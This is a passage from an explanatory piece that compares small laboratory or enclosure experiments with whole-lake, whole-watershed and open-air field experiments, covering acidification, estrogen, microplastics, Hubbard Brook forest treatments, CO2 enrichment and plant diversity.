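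The years after acidification provide stronger evidence. The lake returned to its original pH by the mid-1990s, and every lost species came back except the shrimp. Milling found that the total weight of trout in the lake averaged 463 kilograms in 1977 and 1978, shortly before the shrimp disappeared, and 284 kilograms from 2011 to 2016, a fall of 39 percent. In nearby Lake 224, which was never acidified, total trout weight fell by 12 percent over a similar period. The trout in Lake 223 also grew more slowly, and fewer young ones reached adulthood.

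Larvae of the phantom midge *Chaoborus* had replaced the shrimp as the main invertebrate predator in open water, but together they weighed only about a fifth as much as the shrimp had. Milling's explanation is that less energy now reached the trout. Because only one lake was treated, other differences between the 1970s and the 2010s could have contributed. Lakehead University's *Can a Tiny Shrimp Reverse an Environmental Disaster?* describes a more direct test, still under way, in which Michael Rennie's team released shrimp into the lake from 2018 to 2021. It reports that the shrimp are now abundant, but that it is too early to tell whether the trout will recover.

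### What the mud did to the acid

An experimenter in a laboratory chooses a pH and holds it there. A government that wants to limit acid rain also has to know how far a given amount of acid will lower the pH of a lake, and mud affects the answer. Each sulphate ion from sulphuric acid comes with two hydrogen ions. Where there is no oxygen, certain bacteria use sulphate in its place to break down dead organic matter, written here as CH₂O:

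SO₄²⁻ + 2H⁺ + 2CH₂O → H₂S + 2CO₂ + 2H₂O

This uses up both hydrogen ions, neutralising the acid. The effect lasts only while the sulphide stays in the mud, usually bound to iron, because oxygen can turn it back into sulphuric acid.

How much acid the bacteria neutralise depends on how long the water stays. Suppose the mud removes sulphate at a rate proportional to its concentration C, so that each square metre of lake loses vC a year to the mud, and the outflow carries away Cz/T, where z is the average depth and T the residence time. The share of the sulphate that ends up in the mud is then

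v / (v + z/T)

If a lake is five metres deep and its mud removes the sulphate from a half-metre depth of water each year, the mud removes half the incoming sulphate when water stays in the lake for ten years, but only 9 percent when it stays for one year. An aquarium without mud removes no sulphate this way.

Schindler, Frost and colleagues (1990), in *Comparisons between experimentally- and atmospherically-acidified lakes during stress and recovery*, found that simple models of this kind worked well in Lake 223, in the south basin of Lake 302 and in Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin, which a separate team had acidified. In all three, bacteria neutralised an important part of the acid, mostly by using up sulphate, and neutralised more as sulphate increased.

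The three lakes also changed in similar ways, although their fish and locations differed. Fish reproduction was impaired by pH 5.8 and had stopped by pH 5.0, except for yellow perch in Little Rock Lake. The similarity makes it much harder to attribute the result to something peculiar to Lake 223.

The whole-lake experiments also left out the soil. The researchers poured acid straight into the water, whereas acid rain also soaks through soil and can carry dissolved aluminium into a lake. Surveys of rain-acidified lakes could not separate the effects of the acid from those of the aluminium. Schindler and Mills's team could conclude that hydrogen ions alone were enough to cause the changes in Lake 223, but not that aluminium is harmless elsewhere. Records from rain-acidified lakes in eastern Ontario matched the experiments in most respects, which suggests that leaving out the soil did not change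 the main result.

The surveys had also wrongly led researchers to expect that algae would grow less, dead matter would decay more slowly and nutrients would decline as a lake became acid. None of this happened in Lake 223. If anything, algae grew slightly more in acidified lakes, probably because light reached deeper into the water.

### Lake 260

Sewage contains natural estrogens from people and the synthetic estrogen EE2 from birth-control pills, and treatment does not remove them completely. Male fish downstream of some sewage outfalls make vitellogenin, a protein females use to make egg yolk, and some have eggs in their testes.

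In this case, laboratory tests had revealed the danger first, showing that fish reproduced less at EE2 concentrations from under 1 to 5 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per litre. *Roe, Interrupted* (Spivey, 2004) describes a test by Jon Nash and colleagues in Belgium that followed zebrafish over three generations, starting with 720 fish in 60 groups. Low doses seriously damaged breeding, mainly because males with impaired fertility still took part in courtship and got in the way of the others. A test on single fish or on eggs alone could not have shown this interference.

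It remained unclear whether wild populations would shrink. Most young fish die anyway, and if fewer hatch, those that do face less competition and may live longer. A population can sometimes withstand a large loss of eggs this way, so a drop in egg production in an aquarium does not necessarily mean fewer fish in the wild.

Karen Kidd and her colleagues tested this in Lake 260, which covers 34 hectares. They studied it and two reference lakes for two years, added EE2 to Lake 260 in the summers of 2001 to 2003, and followed all three lakes for two more years. Three times a week during those summers, they dissolved the estrogen in a little alcohol and poured it into the wash of a boat's propeller. *Collapse of a fish population after exposure to a synthetic estrogen* (Kidd et al., 2007) reports average concentrations of 6.1, 5.0 and 4.8 nanograms per litre in the three summers, within the range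 found in sewage. If the warm upper layer was four metres deep, it held about seven grams of EE2 at a time.

After seven weeks, male fathead minnows had about a thousand times as much vitellogenin as males in the reference lakes. By the following spring, their testes made up 0.4 percent of their body weight, compared with 1.4 and 2.3 percent in the reference lakes, and all the males examined had delayed sperm development. In the spring of 2003, four of the nine males examined had eggs in their testes.

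The minnow population in Lake 260 collapsed in the autumn of 2002, when almost no young fish appeared. Fathead minnows mature in their second year and few live past it, so most spawn in only one season and two bad years in a row are catastrophic. The average catch per trap net was 180 and 50 fish in the two years before the estrogen additions, and 0.1 in 2005. Catches in one reference lake, Lake 442, also varied widely, from 10 to 490, but they never fell as low as in Lake 260, and the young fish never disappeared.

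The laboratory tests correctly identified the direct effect on reproduction and roughly the dose that causes it. Kidd's team added evidence that a wild population did not make up for the damage.

### The rest of the food web

Kidd's team reported in *Direct and indirect responses of a freshwater food web* that algae, bacteria, zooplankton and bottom-dwelling invertebrates did not decline during the three summers, so the estrogen was evidently not poisoning them. But the lake trout lost much of their food when the minnow population collapsed. Kidd told The Naked Scientists' *Female Hormones Feminising Fish* that her team had not expected this indirect effect.

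The estrogen may have harmed the trout directly, since they also lived in the dosed lake. But the team added it to the warm upper layer, and lake trout spend the summer in the cold water below, which probably reduced their exposure.

In the earlier Lake 223 experiment, too, the fathead minnow was among the first fish to disappear and the trout went hungry. Someone who knew this and the laboratory threshold for minnows could have predicted at least the direction of the effect on the trout in Lake 260. Neither laboratory result would have been enough without knowledge of what the trout ate.

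A small experiment can also show an indirect effect if it includes the right animals. In *Synthetic estrogen directly affects fish biomass*, researchers added 28 nanograms of EE2 per litre, about five times the concentration in Lake 260, to tanks of plankton. EE2 had little effect in tanks without fish. In tanks with roach, which eat zooplankton, the total weight of roach fell and that of zooplankton rose, presumably because fewer roach were eating them. These changes are the upper half of a trophic cascade. The tanks had no predators of roach, so the experiment could not have shown what happened to the trout. The review *Endocrine disruption in aquatic systems* found very few studies of food-web effects from hormone-disrupting chemicals.

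The minnows in Lake 260 recovered faster than the shrimp in Lake 223. The minnows' reproduction kept failing for two years after the estrogen additions stopped, but *Recovery of a Wild Fish Population from Whole-Lake Additions* reports that vitellogenin in the males was back to normal by the third year. According to Kidd, the population recovered in three summers. A few minnows had survived and could breed again once the estrogen was gone. No shrimp were left in Lake 223, and none returned until people brought them. Toxicity tests give no information about recovery, which depends on whether any of the species survive and whether others can reach the lake.

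Estrogen that feminises male fish does not necessarily cause a collapse like the one in Lake 260. *Populations of a cyprinid fish are self-sustaining despite widespread feminization of males* (Hamilton, Nicol and colleagues, 2014) used DNA from roach in English rivers that receive sewage to estimate how many fish were contributing to the next generation, and concluded that the populations were sustaining themselves. Several differences between the lake and the rivers may matter: the lake's fish could not leave, the dose was steady all summer, and the fathead minnow has one chance to breed while a roach has several. Pearl dace, a longer-lived minnow in Lake 260, had not suffered the same collapse by the time of the 2007 paper.

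### Microplastics in Lake 378

The most recent whole-lake pollution experiment with a close small-scale counterpart tests microplastics, pieces of plastic no bigger than a grain of rice. In 2021, researchers at the Experimental Lakes Area hung large enclosures with closed bottoms in Lake 378 and added three kinds of plastic. The planned concentrations ranged from zero to 29,240 particles per litre (*Informing the Exposure Landscape*, 2024). Langenfeld, Bucci and colleagues found little effect on the zooplankton (*Microplastics at Environmentally Relevant Concentrations Had Minimal Impacts on Pelagic Zooplankton Communities*). A study of the same lake, accompanied by a dataset by Hoellein (2025), found no detectable effect on photosynthesis or respiration in the enclosures.

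A team led by Chelsea Rochman of the University of Toronto then treated the whole lake, mixing in about a gallon of brightly coloured plastic particles in each of three years (Pulitzer Center, *As Microplastics Pollute Every Corner of the Great Lakes*, 2026). *Ingestion and impacts of microplastics on the plankton food web* (Milne, 2025) compares the lake with untreated Lake 373 over the four years before the additions and the first two years after they began.

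The two scales largely agree so far. Changes in the plankton were small, and some may have started before any plastic was added. Zooplankton had swallowed an average of 0.007 particles each. But in the second year, larvae of the midge *Chaoborus*, which eat zooplankton, were significantly shorter and their total weight had fallen. The enclosures ran in a single year, so they could not have shown such a delayed effect. However, the decline was seen in only one year in one lake, and midge numbers change for many reasons. The third year of additions should help settle whether the plastic caused it.

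Staggs (2026), in *The fate of microplastics in the littoral zone*, found that plastic particles washed up on the lake's shore return to shallow water between one ice-free season and the next. An enclosure in open water has no shore, so plastic in it can only float, sink, stick to the walls or get eaten. Graduate students dissecting fish from the lake also found particles that had passed from the stomach into the flesh, which matters to people who eat fish whether or not it harms the fish.

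## Forests: treated watersheds at Hubbard Brook and trees in raised carbon dioxide

A forest lacks the fairly clear boundary that a shore gives a lake. Water and nutrients move through the soil from one patch of trees to the next, so an experimenter who treats one patch cannot tell how much of the treatment has drained away. In 1960 Herbert Bormann, a botanist at Dartmouth College, suggested to the head of a US Forest Service research station in the White Mountains of New Hampshire that researchers could measure the chemistry of a small mountain stream to work out what the whole forest above it was losing. Bormann and Gene Likens, a lake and stream ecologist, began the measurements in 1963 at the station, the Hubbard Brook Experimental Forest.

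### Why a small watershed counts as one unit

The streams that feed Hubbard Brook each drain their own small watershed, with a ridge on either side. The Ecological Society of America describes six on the south-facing slopes as similar in soil, trees and rock, and roughly 10 to 40 hectares each. The bedrock beneath them is nearly watertight. Rain and snow can therefore leave a watershed in only two ways, down the stream or into the air, by evaporation and through the leaves of the trees. Researchers measure the rain in gauges and the stream where it runs through a V-shaped notch in a small dam. The part that goes into the air is very hard to measure directly, so they get it by subtraction:

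E = P − Q

P is rain and snow, Q is streamflow and E is evapotranspiration, the water that returns to the air, all in centimetres of water spread over the watershed. Green and Campbell, in the hydrology chapter of the site's online book, report that on average about 60 percent of the precipitation leaves in the stream and 40 percent returns to the air. Subtracting Q from P gives E only if the soil holds the same amount of water at the end of the year as at the start. The Hubbard Brook year therefore begins on 1 June, after the snow has melted, when the amount of water in the soil varies least from year to year.

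The same method works for nutrients. If an element has a concentration c_rain in the rain and c_stream in the stream, the watershed gains

c_rain P − c_stream Q

of it each year. In *Interactions Between Major Biogeochemical Cycles in Terrestrial Ecosystems* (Likens, Bormann and Johnson, 1981), the team explains that water carries so much of what enters and leaves a forest that the ridge dividing the water makes a sensible boundary for the nutrients too. Ecologists usually draw the edges of a forest plot for their own convenience.

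The calculation leaves out any nitrogen that escapes as gas, and it shows only the net change, so an element that stays in the watershed could be in the soil or in new wood. But it covers every slope, wet hollow and patch of thin soil at once. Timothy Fahey makes this point in the book's biogeochemistry chapter, where he calls the stream an integrated measurement of a complex landscape.

### Watershed 2, felled and kept bare

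In November and December 1965, the researchers had every tree and shrub on Watershed 2 cut down and left in place. Over the next three summers, they applied herbicide to prevent regrowth. They left nearby Watershed 6 uncut as the reference.

Likens, Bormann and colleagues (1970), in *Effects of Forest Cutting and Herbicide Treatment on Nutrient Budgets*, reported the first two years. Streamflow was 33 centimetres higher in the first year than they would have expected from an uncut forest, an increase of 39 percent, and 27 centimetres or 28 percent higher in the second. The chemistry changed far more. Nitrate in the stream was 41 times its normal concentration in the first year and 56 times in the second, and it exceeded the recommended limit for drinking water almost continuously. The table shows the net losses for 1967–68, in kilograms per hectare:

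| Element | Watershed 2 (felled) | Watershed 6 (uncut) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, as nitrate | 142 | none (a net gain) |
| Calcium | 90 | 9.2 |
| Potassium | 36 | 1.6 |
| Aluminium | 24 | 3.1 |
| Magnesium | 18 | 2.6 |
| Sodium | 17 | 7.0 |

In an uncut forest, microbes in the soil break down dead leaves and release ammonium, and roots take up most of it. On Watershed 2 the microbes kept working but the roots were dead, so the ammonium built up and other bacteria turned it into nitrate, which washes out easily. Each ammonium ion they convert also releases two hydrogen ions, which push calcium, potassium and magnesium off the soil particles, and these leave with the nitrate. The hydrogen ions also lowered the stream's pH from 5.1 to 4.3. *Nutrient loss accelerated by clear-cutting of a forest ecosystem* (Bormann, Likens and colleagues, 1968) reports that the nitrogen lost in the first year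 equaled the amount an undisturbed forest turns over in a year.

Soil samples would probably have missed this loss. A hectare of forest soil commonly contains several thousand kilograms of nitrogen, most of it in organic matter, so losing 142 kilograms changes the total by only a few percent, which is less than soil can vary over a few metres. The loss was obvious in the stream because the stream normally carries very little nitrate.

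A potted seedling would have been no better, because its living roots would have taken up the nitrate. An experimenter who cut the seedling and kept the pot bare might well have found nitrate in the drainage and so discovered the mechanism. But the pot could not have shown how much nitrate a mountainside loses, or that the stream would carry an extra 3,300 cubic metres of water per hectare in the first year, since that depends on how much water the whole canopy had been using.

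The concentrations rose only about five months after the felling, so a shorter experiment would have missed the rise. Green and Campbell cite an estimate that water takes a median of 50 to 200 days to reach the stream in Watershed 3, another uncut watershed, so some delay is normal.

The felling experiment on Watershed 2 led to a national debate about clearcutting, but it was a poor guide to ordinary logging. Although the watershed was a real forest of realistic size, the treatment was far harsher than logging because it included spraying the ground for three summers. The Hubbard Brook team later tested commercial methods that let plants grow back at once. Fahey reports in the chapter on forest management that the loss of nitrogen as nitrate increased by about 50 percent after cutting in strips and by 128 percent after clearcutting a single block. The forest on Watershed 2 has also grown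 back at much the same rate as those on other clearcut sites, so its huge loss of nutrients was a poor predictor of regrowth.

### Calcium on Watershed 1

The team's first sample of rain at Hubbard Brook, collected in July 1963, had a pH of 4.25. Unpolluted rain there would have a pH of about 5.2, with about a ninth as many hydrogen ions. Likens recalls in his essay for the Blue Planet Prize (2003) that the researchers did not know at the time why the rain was so acid or what it meant. The cause was sulphur and nitrogen from burning fuel.

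Acid rain removes calcium from soil as the nitrate did on Watershed 2, but much more slowly. Likens estimates that it washed out about 850 kilograms per hectare between 1940 and 1990, and that the soil lost up to half of the calcium that plants can use. That is an average of 17 kilograms per hectare a year, too little for a short experiment to detect in the soil. The total weight of the trees also stopped increasing after 1982, which surprised the team. Lack of calcium was a plausible cause, but the forest also had diseased beech trees, declining birches and, in 1998, a severe ice storm, so the recorded declines in calcium and growth were not enough to show that one caused the other.

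In October 1999 a helicopter spread 41 tonnes of pelleted wollastonite, a calcium silicate mineral, over the 11.8 hectares of Watershed 1. This added about a tonne of calcium per hectare (published figures range from 850 to 1,189 kilograms), roughly what the soil had lost during the century. The LTER Network, which links long-term ecological research sites in the United States, announced at the time that researchers would follow the effects for 50 years.

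Battles, Fahey and colleagues (2014), in *Restoring Soil Calcium Reverses Forest Decline*, compared the trees with those on Watershed 6. The table gives five-year averages, with growth and litter in tonnes per hectare per year:

| | Watershed 6, 2002–2007 | Watershed 1, 2002–2007 | Difference | Watershed 6, 2007–2012 | Watershed 1, 2007–2012 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood growth | 2.27 | 3.05 | +34% | 3.48 | 3.77 | +8% |
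| Leaves and other fine litter | 2.86 | 2.88 | +1% | 2.73 | 3.12 | +14% |
| Total growth above ground | 5.13 | 5.93 | +16% | 6.21 | 6.89 | +11% |
| Leaf area per area of ground | 6.22 | 6.68 | +7% | 6.44 | 7.34 | +14% |

The total weight of living trees on Watershed 1 fell until about 2001 and then began to recover, but the increase became significant only between 2006 and 2011. The trees on Watershed 6 still weighed less in 2012 than in 1997. A five-year experiment would have shown faster wood growth but no clear recovery in the total weight of living trees.

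The 34 percent difference in wood growth comes from the years just after the ice storm, so it may partly reflect faster recovery on Watershed 1. The storm damaged both watersheds, and Battles and colleagues think the calcium helped trees on Watershed 1 recover. That would explain why the difference had shrunk to 8 percent by the second period. The difference in total growth was steadier, at 16 and then 11 percent.

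Most of the gain came from sugar maple. The calcium did not help the beeches or significantly improve the birches. Red spruce suffered less winter damage but did not yet grow significantly faster. Photosynthesis in sugar maple seedlings did not increase significantly, even though the mature maples grew fuller crowns, so someone who had measured only photosynthesis in seedlings could easily have concluded that calcium did nothing.

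Small experiments had already suggested that calcium would help sugar maples. Adding large amounts of lime had reversed the trees' decline on acid soils, and a study of small plots at Hubbard Brook had found that calcium helped them heal their wounds. The watershed experiment provided evidence that replacing the calcium lost in the 20th century was enough to restore growth.

The calcium silicate also had two side effects that the team had not expected. Streamflow from Watershed 1 fell by about 20 percent for three years because the trees were using more water. Felling a forest increases streamflow by a similar amount, according to Green, Bailey and colleagues (2013) in *Decreased water flowing from a forest amended with calcium silicate*.

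The second side effect took a decade to appear. *Acid rain mitigation experiment shifts a forested watershed from a net sink* (2016) reported that Watershed 1, which had been gaining nitrogen overall, had begun to lose it. By 2013 its stream carried away about 30 times as much dissolved inorganic nitrogen as the streams in the neighbouring reference watersheds. Treating the soil for one kind of nutrient loss had evidently started another. The growth measurements published in 2014 did not show this loss, and a small plot without a stream would not have shown it either.

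### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest results from Hubbard Brook come mainly from watersheds that researchers treated decades ago. In the winter of 1983–84 they had all the trees on Watershed 5 cut and removed, branches included. Sugar maple was the most common tree in the young forest for the first several years, so a three-year study of seedlings would have predicted a maple forest. But between about 10 and 30 years after the cutting, nearly all the young maples died on the middle and upper slopes, where the soil had lost the most calcium.

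Measurements in Watershed 5 also show that a result can depend on when researchers measure it. Soil carbon had hardly changed three years after the harvest, had fallen significantly after eight, and was back near its original level after fifteen.

In 2025 Emily Bernhardt of Duke University and her colleagues compared over 60 years of stream records from Watersheds 5, 1 and 6. The Cary Institute's *Forests recovering from acid rain mine rocks for nutrients* reports that the stream in Watershed 5 had been far less acid than its neighbours since 1987. That stream had also carried away more calcium and silica than the stream in Watershed 1, where researchers had spread tonnes of both. Calcium by itself might have come from what remained in the soil, but silica comes mostly from rock, so the two together suggest that minerals were breaking down faster.

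Bernhardt argues that the young trees, short of nutrients, put more into roots and into feeding the microbes that extract nutrients from rock. This gives the trees phosphorus but also releases calcium, which washes into the stream. The stream becomes less acid while the soil loses its ability to neutralise acid. The Hubbard Brook Ecosystem Study's *What's New* (2026) is more tentative about the trees' role. It treats the faster breakdown of minerals as established but says only that a shortage of phosphorus may have caused it. For much of the past 40 years, anyone judging Watershed 5 by the acidity of its stream would have thought it was recovering well.

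The reference watersheds have changed too. Since about 2010, evapotranspiration from four of them has risen by about 30 percent, for uncertain reasons. Soil emissions of carbon dioxide in and around Hubbard Brook rose abruptly from 2012 or 2013, and warm-season emissions had roughly doubled by 2020. Researchers can still compare a treated watershed with its neighbour, since both have had the same weather and air. But an experiment from the 1960s measured the effect of felling a forest that used less water than today's.

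### Crops in chambers and in open fields

A helicopter can spread calcium over a watershed, but the wind would soon blow away any extra carbon dioxide released there. Researchers studying how plants respond to the gas have therefore had to work at smaller scales, beginning with pots in greenhouses and growth chambers.

Most plants, including wheat, rice, soybeans and nearly all trees, are C3 plants. At today's concentrations, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in their leaves works far below full speed, so more carbon dioxide should increase photosynthesis. C4 plants such as maize and sorghum first concentrate the gas inside their leaves, so extra carbon dioxide does little to increase their photosynthesis. Both types can partly close their leaf pores when carbon dioxide is plentiful, which saves water.

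In the 1990s, crop scientists increasingly used free-air carbon dioxide enrichment, or FACE. Pipes around a plot in an open field release the gas on the upwind side, and a computer adjusts the flow as the wind changes. The plants grow in normal soil, rain and sunshine, and insects can reach them. The US Agricultural Research Service describes plots 66 feet across, kept at 550 parts per million when the normal level was 380. Each plot covers about 315 square metres, while enclosures typically covered less than four.

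In 2006 Stephen Long of the University of Illinois and his colleagues compared chamber and open-air experiments in *Science*. The chamber results, adjusted to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, implied that yields would rise by 31 percent for wheat, 32 percent for soybeans and 18 percent for C4 crops. In the open-air plots, the increases were 13 percent, 14 percent and zero. The difference mattered because forecasts of world food supply relied on the chamber results and assumed that extra carbon dioxide would offset much of the harm from heat and drought.

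Long's team blamed conditions inside the enclosures, including trapped heat, poor airflow and high humidity. Small pots may also explain the gain in C4 crops. They dry out quickly, which gives plants that use less water an advantage they would not have in a moist field.

Tubiello, Amthor and colleagues (2007), in *Crop Response to Elevated CO2 and World Food Supply*, replied that the conclusion was wrong. They argued that the two kinds of experiment gave rather similar results when compared properly, and that the difference was not statistically significant. Part of their objection was technical. Older chamber experiments had often doubled the concentration, from perhaps 330 to 660 parts per million, while the field plots went from about 370 to 550. Someone has to convert one into the other, and the answer depends on the method. A common formula for the gain in yield is

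gain = β ln(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the normal concentration, C is the raised one and β measures how strongly the crop responds. If doubling the gas raises yield by 33 percent, β is 0.48. The same crop should then gain about 18 percent when the gas rises from 380 to 550, but 22 percent if the starting point is 350. The choice of starting point alone therefore moves the chamber prediction by four percentage points.

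That is not enough to turn 31 percent into 13, but Tubiello and colleagues were right that the chamber and open-air experiments differed in more than the walls. There were also few open-air experiments in 2006. By 2021 there were nearly 250 sets of open-air results, in which C3 crops yielded about 18 percent more on average with an extra 200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 10 percent more where nitrogen was short. The chamber experiments had correctly shown that C3 crops would yield more, but Long was probably right that they overstated the gain. The evidence for his conclusion that C4 crops gain only in drought has held up well.

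### Young trees and the nitrogen supply

Trees live longer than crops, and most forests are unfertilized. The first large open-air experiments on trees used young plantations because young trees are short enough to surround with pipes. Across four of these sites, total growth rose by an average of 23 percent at the carbon dioxide concentrations expected later this century, and this seemed to be a general rule.

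One of the four was a sweetgum plantation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the experiment ran for 12 years, with two plots at 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide and three untreated. Richard Norby and his colleagues reported in *CO2 enhancement of forest productivity constrained by limited nitrogen availability* (2010) that the treated trees grew consistently faster for the first six years. The gain was 24 percent in 2001 to 2003 but had fallen to 9 percent by 2008. Measurements of the leaves and of the whole stand both indicated that the trees were running short of nitrogen.

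Ecologists call this progressive nitrogen limitation. Faster growth locks up nitrogen in wood and in litter that rots slowly, so less is available for later growth. Suppose that each tonne of growth locks up q kilograms of nitrogen, and that the forest receives I kilograms of new nitrogen a year. Trees can grow faster than this supply allows by drawing on the nitrogen already circulating between soil and leaves, but in the long run growth settles at

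G = I / q

This formula does not include the concentration of carbon dioxide, just as the formula for algae under heavy grazing did not include the nutrient supply. If 5 kilograms of nitrogen arrive each year and each tonne of growth locks up half a kilogram, growth settles at 10 tonnes a year. Extra carbon dioxide might raise it to 12.4 tonnes at first, but the trees would lock up 6.2 kilograms of nitrogen a year, 1.2 more than arrives. The supply of circulating nitrogen would shrink until growth fell back to 10 tonnes.

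Real forests can escape this in two ways. Trees can make wood that contains less nitrogen, which lowers q, or they can grow more roots and feed more sugar to soil microbes, which may release nitrogen from old organic matter and so raise I. The conference abstract *Effects of CO2 enrichment and nitrogen addition on forest productivity* notes that some forests in these experiments kept their gains for up to a decade while others lost them, and it suggests land history and nitrogen from polluted air as possible reasons.

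Nitrogen was also becoming scarcer in the untreated plots at Oak Ridge. Norby regards this as normal for a maturing plantation and thinks the extra carbon dioxide made it worse. With only two treated plots, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Either way, small experiments can miss the decline in growth. A seedling in fertilized potting soil has, in effect, unlimited nitrogen, so it would show only the early gain. Even a six-year field experiment would have missed the decline at Oak Ridge.

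### Mature forests in Australia and England

A plantation is also a poor stand-in for an old forest, because young trees are still filling the space between them, while a mature forest has already used most of its space and nutrients. In the 2010s, researchers built rings of canopy-height towers around mature trees.

The first such experiment with several rings was in a eucalypt forest near Sydney that had been undisturbed for 90 years and grows on phosphorus-poor soil. *The fate of carbon in a mature forest under carbon dioxide enrichment* (Jiang et al., 2020) tracks the forest's carbon through four years of treatment. Adding 150 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a 38 percent increase, raised the trees' carbon uptake by 12 percent, but the forest did not store any more carbon. Most of the extra carbon went back into the air, about half of it from the soil, where roots and microbes gave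 off more carbon dioxide.

Someone who measured photosynthesis with a chamber clamped onto a leaf would have correctly found an increase, but might have wrongly predicted more wood. Jiang concluded, in the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Don't look to mature forests to soak up carbon dioxide emissions*, that extra carbon dioxide can increase carbon storage only where the trees are younger or the soil is more fertile. That was a broad claim to base on one forest. With three treated rings, the experiment could rule out a large gain in wood, but it might have missed a gain of a few percent.

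An experiment in central England soon tested the claim in a woodland of oaks about 180 years old. It also adds about 150 parts per million of carbon dioxide, to three plots, and leaves three others untreated. Norby, Loader and colleagues (2024) reported in *Enhanced woody biomass production in a mature temperate forest under elevated CO2* that total growth was 9.7 percent higher in the treated plots in the sixth year and 11.5 percent higher in the seventh. The extra growth came to about 1.7 tonnes of dry matter per hectare per year, nearly all of it wood.

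The oaks were older than the eucalypts, so age cannot explain why the eucalypts did not grow more. In the Global Plant Council release *Mature forests vital in frontline fight against climate change*, Norby says that the response probably depends on the supply of soil nutrients. The English trees also released more carbon from their fine roots, which may help them obtain nutrients. These explanations are reasonable, but the two forests also differ in species, climate and length of treatment, and we cannot tell from two sites which difference matters. The English gain could also fade, as the gain at Oak Ridge did. The researchers plan to continue into the 2030s, which would give them a longer record than Oak Ridge had.

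### What the rings leave out

Open-air rings avoid the trapped heat of a chamber, but the concentration inside a ring jumps to its target when the gas is turned on, whereas the atmosphere takes decades to get there. The concentration also swings as the wind changes, and a leaf gains less from a gust of extra gas than it loses from an equal dip. With the formula for crops, a plot that spends half its time at 400 parts per million and half at 700 responds like a plot held steadily at 529, although its average is 550. Starting from 380, its gain is about a tenth smaller than it would be at a steady 550. Rings may therefore understate the effect of carbon dioxide somewhat, while chambers overstate it.

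Apart from the added carbon dioxide, the air between the trees is today's air. Most rings add no heat, and if the treated trees use less water, the wind carries away any resulting difference in humidity and temperature. If every forest in a region used less water, the air above them would become drier and warmer and change the trees' response in turn, but no ring is large enough to show this effect.

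No ring has run long enough for trees to die and new ones to replace them. Seven years is about 4 percent of the age of the English oaks. Trees that grow faster may also reach full size and die sooner, so the forest might store less extra carbon than the growth suggests.

A ring on level ground has no stream, so researchers can measure nitrogen in its leaves and soil but cannot add up everything the plot loses, the way they can at Hubbard Brook. However, the whole forest at Hubbard Brook has been exposed to rising carbon dioxide for as long as anyone has measured it, so there is no unexposed forest to compare it with.

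The record there contains something that looks like progressive nitrogen limitation. Lany and colleagues (2026) analysed 32 years of leaf samples from the three main tree species and found that leaf nitrogen rose to a peak in the early 2000s and has declined significantly since. More carbon dioxide could be the cause, but Driscoll and Fakharaei show in the online book's chapter on acid rain that nitrate in the rain has also fallen over the same period, as power plants and vehicles emitted less nitrogen. Either change would lower leaf nitrogen.

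## Small systems whose results held: plant diversity and warnings of collapse

Growth chambers overstated how much extra carbon dioxide raises crop yields, but they correctly showed that a grassland grows less when it loses species. Larger studies, including surveys of wild vegetation, have since found an effect at least as strong. Experiments in flasks and small tanks also correctly showed that a population recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears collapse.

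### Plant diversity and growth

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, most ecologists thought that a few dominant species determined how an ecosystem works. Concern about extinctions then led some to ask whether the number of species also matters, particularly for productivity, the amount of new plant matter an area grows in a year. *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning* (Tilman, Isbell and Cowles, 2014) reviews the two decades of experiments that followed. David Tilman ran several of the best known, so he was a party to the dispute over whether the number of species matters.

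One of the first such experiments came from the Ecotron, the facility that John Lawton had defended for its control over starting conditions. Shahid Naeem and his colleagues built 14 miniature ecosystems there, none larger than a square metre. India Environment Portal's *Inverse proportion* lists mainly herbs, along with plant-eating snails and aphids, parasitic wasps and earthworms. According to *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Function*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, the communities had 9, 15 or 31 species across four feeding levels. Productivity was highest with 31 species and lowest with 9, and the richer communities took up more carbon dioxide. But decomposition below ground did not differ, and soil water content followed no clear pattern.

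In 1997 the ecologist Michael Huston objected that the experiment had "hidden treatments", differences that changed along with the number of species. Naeem's team had used one fixed list of species at each level of diversity. The 14 chambers therefore compared three particular communities, and the most diverse might have grown most because of which plants it contained. More chambers with the same three lists would not have ruled this out.

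Field experimenters dealt with this by choosing the species for each plot at random. In Tilman's first such experiment, at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, the plots measured three metres by three. By the second year, plots with more species had more plant cover and less nitrate left in the soil, and less nitrate washed out below the roots. Nitrogen limits growth there, so the nitrate measurements suggest that the more diverse plots grew more because they took up more nitrogen. A survey of 120 one-square-metre plots in nearby native grassland found the same two patterns.

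A second Cedar Creek experiment used plots of nine metres by nine, and the BIODEPTH project repeated one design at eight European sites, from Sweden to Portugal and Greece. Across the BIODEPTH sites, productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of species, so going from one species to two added about as much as going from 16 to 32. *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* describes the two projects' results as very similar overall, and adds that the effect at Cedar Creek grew stronger over more than a decade. According to Tilman and colleagues, mixtures of many species are usually about twice as productive as the average of the same species grown alone.

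### Selection or complementarity

Choosing species at random introduced a new problem, which Huston and Lonnie Aarssen both pointed out in 1997. Suppose one species in a pool of 20 grows far better than the rest and takes over wherever it is sown. A plot with one random species has a 5 percent chance of containing it, and a plot with 16 has an 80 percent chance. Average growth will rise with the number of species even if the plants don't help one another grow. Ecologists call this the selection effect, or sampling effect. The alternative explanation is complementarity, in which species grow better together, for example because their roots reach different depths.

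In 2001 Michel Loreau and Andy Hector published a way to separate the two. For each species, let M be its yield when grown alone. Let d be the fraction of that yield it reaches in the mixture, minus the fraction of the seed it supplied. For N species, the gain over the yield expected from the plants grown alone is

gain = N × mean(d) × mean(M) + N × cov(d, M)

The first term measures complementarity. The second is the covariance between d and M, and it is large when the species that grow best alone also gain most from the mixture, which is selection. The invented example below shows two species, each supplying half the seed, with yields in grams per square metre:

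| | Grown alone | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 600 | 450 | 375 |
| Species B | 200 | 50 | 125 |
| Total | 400 expected | 500 | 500 |
| Gain from complementarity | | 0 | 100 |
| Gain from selection | | 100 | 0 |

Both mixtures yield 500, but in the first, A has crowded out B, while in the second, both species do better than expected. An experimenter who weighed only the total could not tell them apart. The method needs plots of each species grown alone. Bulling warns against reading the first term as evidence of any single mechanism, since plants may gain from a mixture because clover adds nitrogen to the soil or because diseases spread less easily.

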